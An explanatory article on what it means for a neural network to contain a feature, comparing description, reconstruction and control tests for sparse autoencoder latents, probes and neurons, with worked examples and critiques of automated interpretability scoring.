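# What it means for a neural network to contain a feature when the tests for features disagree

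## What researchers call a feature and how they test for one

A feature is roughly something that an artificial neural network detects in its input and uses, such as a curve in a photograph, a dog's snout, or a passage of French. The word also refers to the part of the network that detects it. Features are the basic units of explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms. Many researchers also hope to use features to find faults in AI systems that do not show in their outputs.

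Researchers look for three kinds of evidence that a network contains a given feature. The first is that a unit inside the network becomes active on the right inputs. The second is that the unit belongs to a set of parts that can be combined, a few at a time, to reconstruct the network's internal activity. The third is that changing the unit changes the output as predicted. A unit can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and then it is unclear what it means to say that the network contains the feature.

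### Activations, neurons and directions

A network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. A list of *n* numbers is a vector, so one can picture an activation as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space. Language models take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one activation per token.

The oldest candidates for features are neurons. In a language model, these are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, where a simple non-linear function acts on each number in the list separately. One such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) typically use "neuron" only for numbers that the architecture singles out in some such way. Other parts of a language model don't single out individual numbers. For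 example, one could apply any invertible transformation to the vectors that first encode words and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, but the individual numbers in those vectors would mean something quite different.

In such places, researchers look at directions. A direction is a fixed vector, and researchers measure an activation along it by taking the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A neuron is a direction that lies along one axis.

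The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation is

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also expect features to be directions because a layer is mostly a weighted sum, so a later neuron can pick out a property in one step only if the property lies along a direction. They add that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one considers the features to be, so the hypothesis alone cannot determine what a feature is.

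### Superposition

A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are *nearly* at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between the features.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that compresses five features into two dimensions, $h = Wx$, and is trained to reconstruct them with $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$. When all five features are usually present, the trained network represents only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

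The geometry shows why it matters that features are usually absent. Neighbouring arrows of length 1 in a pentagon are 72° apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, while arrows two steps apart have one of about −0.81. When a single feature is on, its neighbours give a false reading of 0.31, which a small negative *b* cancels, and ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. If two features two steps apart are on, each reads only 0.19 while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, so the network recovers only the inactive one. But if each feature is on 10% of the time, two or more of the five coincide on only about 8% of inputs, and the saving in space outweighs the errors.

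Superposition would explain why real networks contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must serve several features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A monosemantic unit carries a single meaning, though people disagree on the criteria for that. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, as when a network has two neurons and two features, each stored along a diagonal, so that both neurons respond to both features.

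Researchers dispute how far large trained networks rely on superposition. *Zoom In* introduced the term using a circuit in InceptionV1, where a clean car detector in one layer seemed to spread over a group of dog neurons in the next. Cammarata, who co-wrote that essay, withdrew this reading in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that no later neuron reads the combination back out, so nothing was hidden in the circuit. He also estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one thing.

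### The tools: dictionaries, probes, steering and ablation

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, researchers have to find the directions some other way. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts out of a large stock. Each part is a latent. In the form that *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) sets out, an encoder first decides how strongly each latent fires on an activation *x*:

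$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

With *n* numbers in *x* and *m* latents, usually many more than *n*, the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has *m* rows and *n* columns. Latent *i* fires when the dot product of row *i* with *x*, plus a constant, comes out above zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Column *i* of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ that latent *i* adds when it fires, and the *m* columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

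$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction more accurate. The second term penalizes every latent that fires, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. It multiplies each $f_i$ by the length of its direction $d_i$ because otherwise training could halve every $f_i$, double every $d_i$, and reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents.

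No term in this loss measures meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this that if two features always occur together, no objective of this type can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always appear together at strength 1. Two latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the second term of the loss. One latent along the sum of the two directions adds about 1.41 and rebuilds the activation equally well, so merging the features gives a lower loss.

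A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, such as French and non-French sentences. A linear probe consists of a direction in activation space and a threshold. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but doesn't establish whether the network uses it.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a network's activations while it runs, then observing the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat an MLP neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, because the neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the model's running total.

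Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one language model, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

That last result reflects a renewed interest in neurons as the place to look for features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is critical of this return to neurons. It applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Researchers therefore disagree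 about whether to look for features in the neurons or in a learned dictionary.

### What the word "feature" has meant

Researchers acknowledged in the founding papers that they had no definition of a feature. Olah and colleagues begin by claiming that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and correspond to directions, while their glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning any rule that assigns a number to each input. They also say that weights connect features into circuits, which makes a feature a basic step in an algorithm that one could in principle read off the weights.

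Two years later Elhage and colleagues weighed three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it counts *cat plus car* as a feature, though it looks like a mixture of two. The second, a property that humans understand, would exclude any chemical structure that a protein-folding model might learn before anyone has a concept for it. They wrote their paper with the third in mind, a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, though they called it "slightly circular". Oddly, under this definition, checking whether a network contains a feature requires knowing what a larger network would do. Cammarata's work suggests a further difficulty. In lower-capacity versions of InceptionV1, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while higher-capacity versions have separate neurons for specific cars. If neurons keep dividing this way as capacity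 grows, the definition cannot determine whether *car* is one feature or many.

A fifth meaning comes from causal representation learning, a neighbouring field whose usage Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare with that of interpretability in *Position*. Researchers in that field assume that a set of hidden factors generated the data, and ask when those factors can be recovered. The toy networks with their pentagons work similarly. Elhage and colleagues had no independent knowledge of the true features, so they made synthetic data in which each input number is a feature by definition. They showed that superposition can happen when the features are given, but not how to recognise a feature in a network whose features are unknown.

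| A feature is... | For French text, that would be... | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a property of the input | the fact that a passage is in French | Elhage and colleagues, who find the human-understandable version too narrow |
| something inside the network that stands for the property | the neuron, direction or latent that fires on French | Olah and colleagues |
| a primitive of computation | a node through which the network arrives at French words | Olah and colleagues, on circuits |
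| what a large enough network would give a neuron to | French, provided that big models reliably form a French neuron | Elhage and colleagues |
| an assumed latent factor | the writer's choice of language, taken as one cause of the text | causal representation learning, as Joshi and colleagues describe it |

Joshi and colleagues define a feature minimally, as any subspace of the representation (one direction or several together), and treat its meaning as a separate question that requires evidence. Under other proposals, a feature must both predict a property and have causal relevance, or features fall on a spectrum.

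### Vehicles and contents

A distinction from philosophy clears up some of this disorder. A representation has a vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and a content, what that state stands for. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is their content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to networks, where a neuron or a direction is a vehicle, and a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment is a content. A philosopher's essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects passages in which the founding papers use "feature" for both. *Zoom In* describes features connected by weights, which must be inside the network, and also "dog related features, including heads", which must be in the picture.

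Sliding between the vehicle and content senses of "feature" changes how many features are counted. The glossary of *Zoom In* calls the neuron for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts a single "polysemantic feature", while *Toy Models of Superposition* would usually call it a neuron that responds to several features. The disagreement is only apparent, because both describe one vehicle with several contents. Distinguishing vehicle from content also separates two research questions that call for different methods: whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy things, and which layer and units do the representing.

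Distinguishing vehicles (here, activations) from contents (what they stand for) does not provide a rule for matching the two. Williams and colleagues recount a dispute about this matching. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and interpreted the result as the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that the probes often picked up correlates of truth in the training data, and that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then shifted activations along directions that their own probes had found, and got models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The dispute was about what the activations stood for and what sort of evidence could show it, so calling them "vehicles" would not have shortened it.

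A single neuron can raise the same difficulty. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in both a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The inputs that activate it seem unrelated, but its output has one plain function. When they judge neurons by their outputs, Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A reader's comment under the philosopher's essay had already identified the subtler confusion that some researchers find features by local statistics and others by their effect on the whole computation.

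### One unit and three tests

A candidate unit is anything that someone has proposed as a feature but not yet tested. An example is a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a middle layer of a language model. A researcher looks at the passages that activate the latent most strongly, sees French in all of them, and labels it "French text".

The description test checks whether the stated property predicts when the unit fires, or whether a researcher can read the property from the unit. The researcher runs the model on French, Italian, computer code and English with a few French loanwords, and compares the latent's firing with the language of each passage. If the latent does not fire on half the French, or fires on Italian too, the label is wrong or at least too simple. Tigges and colleagues ran a test of this type on neurons, giving written descriptions to a judge model. With random text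 as the comparison, the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage.

A set of units passes the reconstruction test if it rebuilds the activations accurately with few units active at once. Researchers can test a single latent only as part of a dictionary, by deleting it and measuring how much worse the SAE rebuilds activations on French passages. The latent would get the same score with a false label or no label.

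In the control test, researchers change the unit and check whether the output changes as its label implies. If a latent is labeled "French", adding its decoder direction while the model continues an English prompt should make the output drift into French. Ablating the latent should make the model's next-word predictions worse on French text but leave them unchanged on English text.

Several lines of evidence agreed in the case that did most to establish the word "feature". Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Four concern what makes the neurons fire, including photographs, artificial curves and images rotated step by step. The other three concern the weights. The incoming weights contain a procedure for detecting curves, later units for circles and spirals use the neurons as one would expect, and neurons with weights set by hand behave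 much like the originals. These three arguments come close to a control test, although the first two rely on reading the weights. Reconstruction was not an issue because the candidate features were the layer's own neurons.

With SAEs, the tests are less certain to agree. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the common practice of interpreting a latent either by the inputs that maximise it or by interventions along its decoder direction. The description test depends on row *i* of the encoder, and the control test depends on column *i* of the decoder. These are different vectors, and no term in the loss requires them to carry the same meaning.

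Suppose the "French text" latent fires on nearly all French and almost nothing else, and deleting it makes the SAE clearly worse at French, but adding its direction to an English prompt produces more English. Joshi and colleagues list a similar case among the field's frequent disappointments, in which an accurate probe's direction fails to steer reliably. Or suppose the reverse, that a latent turns any output French but fires on only one French passage in ten, because the dictionary has split French among latents for recipes, court rulings and song lyrics. A researcher could conclude that the network has a French feature and one of the tests missed it, that this latent was never the French feature, or that detecting French and producing it are separate things and the word "feature" has been used for both.

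## Identifying a feature by the inputs that activate it

The researcher in the French example labelled a latent after reading the passages that activated it most strongly. Nobody can do this for every latent. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) puts their number at 100,000 to 10 million per model, so language models write most of the labels and other language models check them. Bills and colleagues introduced this procedure, called automated interpretability, for the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, and researchers soon applied it to SAEs.

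### Writing a label and scoring it

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks for SAEs:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record how strongly the latent fires on each token.
2. Cut out windows of 21 tokens: 12 around the strongest peaks, 7 around weaker firings, and 10 from random places.
3. Show a language model 10 of the peak windows and 5 of the weaker ones, and ask it to describe what activates the latent. Its answer is the label.
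4. Give the label to a judge (also a language model) with the 14 remaining windows in shuffled order. The judge predicts which of them activate the latent, and the score is the fraction it gets right.

Random windows alone wouldn't be enough to test a label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that if a latent fires on only 0.01% of tokens, a random sample will probably contain no firings. But the mix of windows affects how to read the score. A judge that always answered "no" would be right on about 10 of the 14 windows, so a useless label can score 0.71. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) avoids this by using four active and four inactive passages. Its score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two groups, which is zero if the label fails completely on either one.

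In a variant called fuzzing, the test marks tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that the way the test items are built can reveal the answer. The activating examples were 17-token windows centred on the strongest activation, so the peak always fell on the ninth token. A rule that used only the positions of the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Published rankings of latents may still be right, but a high score on such items is weak evidence that a label is correct.

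The scores are also noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of their variance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran SAEBench's metrics on the same SAE with different random seeds, and even the better metrics varied more than researchers had assumed. Averaging scores over latents also gives each latent equal weight, though some contribute far more activation than others. Zhang and Wang found that, in dictionaries of thousands of latents, the ten that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of all activation on an input. The latents that contribute most to the activation also tend to be harder to interpret, so the average overstates how interpretable the dictionary is.

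### Precision and sensitivity

A latent can fall short of its label by firing where the property is absent, or by staying silent where it is present. Precision measures how well it avoids the first error, and sensitivity how well it avoids the second:

$$\text{precision} = P(\text{property} \mid \text{fires}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{property})$$

The standard score measures very little of a latent's sensitivity. Suppose 1% of a body of text is French, and the "French text" latent fires on a tenth of the French and on nothing else. Its precision is 100% and its sensitivity is 10%. A judge who knows French will classify all four active windows correctly and misjudge only the 0.9% of random windows that contain French the latent missed, so the expected score is above 0.99. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for neurons also came from a comparison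 with random text, so it doesn't establish how sensitive those neurons are.

Errors of precision can also go unnoticed if they are rare. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One latent was automatically labelled "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff", and so also on "coffin". If coffins made up 2% of its firings, four randomly chosen active windows would include none about 92% of the time. A latent labelled as concerning Morocco fires on the letters "mor", and one labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fires on a photographer's exposure settings. In these cases the latent may be coherent but mislabelled. A different coffee latent did much better, responding to coffee in English, German and Japanese, although it missed "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema".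 The paper presents selected examples, so it shows that such errors exist and are easy to find, but not how common they are.

When a latent doesn't fire on some of the inputs its label describes, it is often unclear whether the latent is insensitive or the label is too broad. If the "French text" latent fires only on French recipes, one could call it insensitive or relabel it "French recipes" and call it excellent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, had it write 10 new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the latent.

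For their main analysis, Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested did well, but of the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, the researchers had people compare texts that had failed to activate a latent with ones that had activated it, without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

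Those 82 latents are only about 6% of the well-labelled ones, but the study kept just 2,061 of the 10,000 latents after excluding those that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. The method also measures sensitivity only to texts like the examples, and sensitivity to the property named in the label may be much lower. If the examples are French recipes, the language model writes more French recipes, so a latent labelled "French" can score 100% even if it ignores all other French.

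Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven SAE designs they tried. One known cause is absorption, in which, for example, a latent for mathematics doesn't activate on algebra because a more specific algebra latent activates instead.

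### Probes and control tasks

A probe is the supervised form of the description test. The researcher starts from a property instead of a unit, and training pushes the probe towards both precision and sensitivity. But the probe may learn to do the task itself, using information that has little to do with the property.

Take a probe for parts of speech. The activation for "walk" identifies the word, so a probe could memorise that "walk" is a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates, even if the network represents nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They assign every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might be an adjective wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The network has no reason to represent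 the random tags, so a probe that predicts them well must be good at memorising. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Linear probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks did, and they were more selective. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

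Control tasks also have problems. A control task always gives a word the same tag, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb in real English. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task unlike language and fairly trivial, since the best strategy is to memorise the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, although a separate comparison had found the opposite. The activations contain the identity of each word, which determines its random tag, so the control task is wrong to assume that they contain nothing that would help with random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead the number of bits needed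 to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Fewer bits are needed when the property is easier to read from the activations.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". A safer conclusion is that it rules out the particular shortcut that the control task imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to choose that shortcut well. Its probes predict whether patching an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Patches using states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes still outperform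 this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

SAE latents might also get good labels even if the network had learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the open Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's usual vector, so that the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

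That last condition suggests this happens because even a random network turns the word "file" into a consistent pattern of activation. An SAE can pick out the pattern, a language model can label it "the word *file*", and a judge can use the label to predict almost perfectly when the pattern will appear. The label accurately describes the input, but it doesn't describe anything the network has learned.

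Some people compared the result to a brain-imaging study of a dead salmon, which had cast doubt on much of that field. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, defenders of SAEs replied that the score was at fault. One commenter noted that all three sample latents for random networks in the paper's appendix fired on single tokens, and such latents are the easiest to label. Anthropic had tried random weights in 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and found many single-token latents and others that its researchers could not make sense of.

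Heap and colleagues' measurements support this reply. In trained networks, latents in later layers fire on a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they stay tied to one or a few. The label scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 also got high label scores, but did not find the same latents when started from different random seeds. So SAEs do find something in trained networks that they don't find in random ones, which Heap and colleagues never denied. But anyone who makes this defence gives up the label score as evidence, because other measurements are needed to see the difference.

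Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The baseline's latents had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE and 0.5 for guessing.

This result is weaker evidence against the description test than it seems, because the encoder determines when a latent fires, and training could still adjust the encoder freely in this baseline. In another baseline, Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. This comparison is more relevant to a test that depends on firing, and it shows that training clearly helped. Still, 30% is a lot for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues also picked,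 for each of several concepts, the single latent that best predicted it. The normal SAE reached an average accuracy of 0.72 and the frozen encoder 0.64, with chance again at 0.5. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

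### One label for many latents

Even when a label is accurate and the latent is both precise and sensitive, the label may fit many other latents equally well. McCann calls this descriptive collision. He reanalysed labels that experts had written by hand for 722 latents from two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. Identifying one latent among 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.50$ bits, but a label supplies only 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven latents with the same label.

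The 82.1% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the 101 "plural nouns" latents come from 18 layers and both models, and a researcher normally knows which layer a latent belongs to. But latents in the same layer and component can also share a label, as ten labelled "she" do. The experts' notes also show that latents with the same label can differ in substance. For example, one "plural nouns" latent fires in algebra and another in scientific writing.

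Ordinary scoring checks a label against only one latent at a time, so it cannot detect collisions, where the same label fits more than one latent. McCann proposes giving the judge pairs of passages, one that activates only the latent in question and one that activates only a similar latent, and asking which passage fits the label better. If one latent fires on French recipes and another on French court rulings, the label "French text" would score about 0.5 for either, because the judge could only guess. McCann has not run this test, which would take roughly 32 times as many calls to the judge.

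### What a pass establishes

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a latent's label as a hypothesis and grades the evidence for it. A few selected examples that activate the latent are weak evidence. Correct predictions of whether the latent activates on unseen passages, including passages where it doesn't, are moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires the label to hold up on deliberately difficult cases, such as "coffins" for a coffee latent, and to distinguish the latent from similar ones.

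A pass at any of these levels supports the conclusion that the unit carries information about the property. This means that, on inputs drawn in the same way as those tested, knowing whether the unit fires changes the probability that the property is present. The latent for "file" in a random network meets this standard, so a pass doesn't show that the network learned the property. It also doesn't show that the network uses the information, since some latents that fire reliably on a concept do not steer the output towards it.

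A latent can also be much more informative when it fires than when it doesn't. When the latent that detects a tenth of the French text fires, the probability that the text is French rises from 1% to 100%. When it doesn't fire, the probability falls only from 1% to 0.9%.

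## Identifying features by how well they rebuild the network's activity

A researcher can run a description test on the "French text" latent alone, but a reconstruction test compares whole dictionaries, so a latent's score depends on the other latents in its dictionary. If the dictionary also has latents for French recipes and French court rulings, they supply much of what the general French latent would add, and deleting it makes the reconstruction only slightly worse. Deleting the same direction from a smaller dictionary might make the reconstruction much worse.

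### Error, sparsity and size

A good dictionary has low reconstruction error, few latents active at once, and not too many latents in total. Besides measuring the squared error, researchers may feed the reconstruction back into the model and see how much worse its predictions get.

A dictionary can easily do well on two of these counts by giving up the third. The coordinate axes of the activation space are few and rebuild every activation exactly, but nearly all of them are active at once. A dictionary with a separate direction for every activation in the data uses only one at a time and makes no errors, but it only copies the data.

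Researchers have no agreed way to weigh an SAE's accuracy against its size and sparsity. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs of several sizes on the small version of GPT-2. The SAE with 768 latents had a squared error of 2.72 and an average of 35.2 active latents per token, while the one with 1,536 latents had an error of 2.22 and an average of 39.5. The second is more accurate but also larger and less sparse, so whether it is better depends on what the researcher wants.

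### Red cubes and blue eggs

Even a perfect reconstruction can leave the features undetermined. Suppose a network is shown cubes and eggs, each either red or blue, and one of its layers computes just two numbers. The first is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A red cube produces the activation (1, 1), and a blue egg produces (−1, −1).

One dictionary has four property directions: red (1, 0), blue (−1, 0), cube (0, 1) and egg (0, −1). It rebuilds the red cube by adding red and cube, each at strength 1. Another has four object directions of length 1, one pointing at each object. It rebuilds the red cube using only its red-cube direction, about (0.71, 0.71), at strength 1.41.

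| | Property dictionary | Object dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | 4 | 4 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Active per object | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity term in the SAE loss | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Training with a sparsity penalty therefore favours the object dictionary. An SAE that allows only one active latent has to learn the objects, while one that allows two could use either dictionary to rebuild the activity without error.

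Suppose the next layer has one neuron that reads only the first number and promotes the word "red", and another that reads only the second and promotes "cube". The network then computes with colour and shape, and no part of it uses "red cube" as a single category. But the next layer doesn't change the activations being reconstructed, so the object dictionary still scores better.

The size of the dictionary normally limits this effect. In an example from Leask and colleagues with three colours and three shapes, an SAE needs six directions to represent each property separately and nine to represent each combination. With ten two-valued properties, the numbers are 20 and 1,024. A small SAE doesn't have enough latents for every combination, but a large one can represent many of them, so the number of latents a researcher chooses partly determines which features the SAE finds.

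### Splitting and absorption

This happens in real SAEs too. In feature splitting, a latent in a small SAE is replaced by several more specific ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues describe an early example from Anthropic (2023), where a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Absorption follows from the same arithmetic as the cubes and eggs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Suppose the network has a direction for each property, and both are equally strong on "lion". If the lion latent points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the activation by itself for a lower penalty, and the "starts with L" latent does not activate. The dictionary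 is no larger and the error is still zero. The training that improves the reconstruction score has therefore made the "starts with L" latent less sensitive and its label less accurate.

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs of any size find what they call canonical units, a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added information the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already contained that information and was now adding it twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second SAE above, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the first. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

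Researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The direction for Albert Einstein used meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents, a language model picked that latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

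The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these parts don't fully describe the Einstein latent. The method also doesn't show that the parts are atomic, since one could try to decompose "German" in the same way. But the two experiments together make it hard to believe that there is a single correct SAE size, because small SAEs miss some features and large SAEs combine some into single latents. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and did not include the largest SAEs, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

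### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Paulo and Belrose kept the size fixed and trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%.

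The threshold is generous. In the toy example, "red" and "red cube" are 45° apart (cosine 0.707), so every decoder direction in the property and object dictionaries would have a match in the other dictionary. Most latents in the real SAEs still had no match.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents still had good labels. One that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a label score of 0.865, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in another SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who trained one SAE and read its labels would have no reason to suspect that this latent depended on the random seed.

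Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. But they trace the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop. There may still be one dictionary that is better than all the others and that training fails to find. The overlap between dictionaries rose with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher for SAEs with a sparsity penalty than for those that keep the *k* largest latents. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with a sparsity penalty, found more than 90% overlap.

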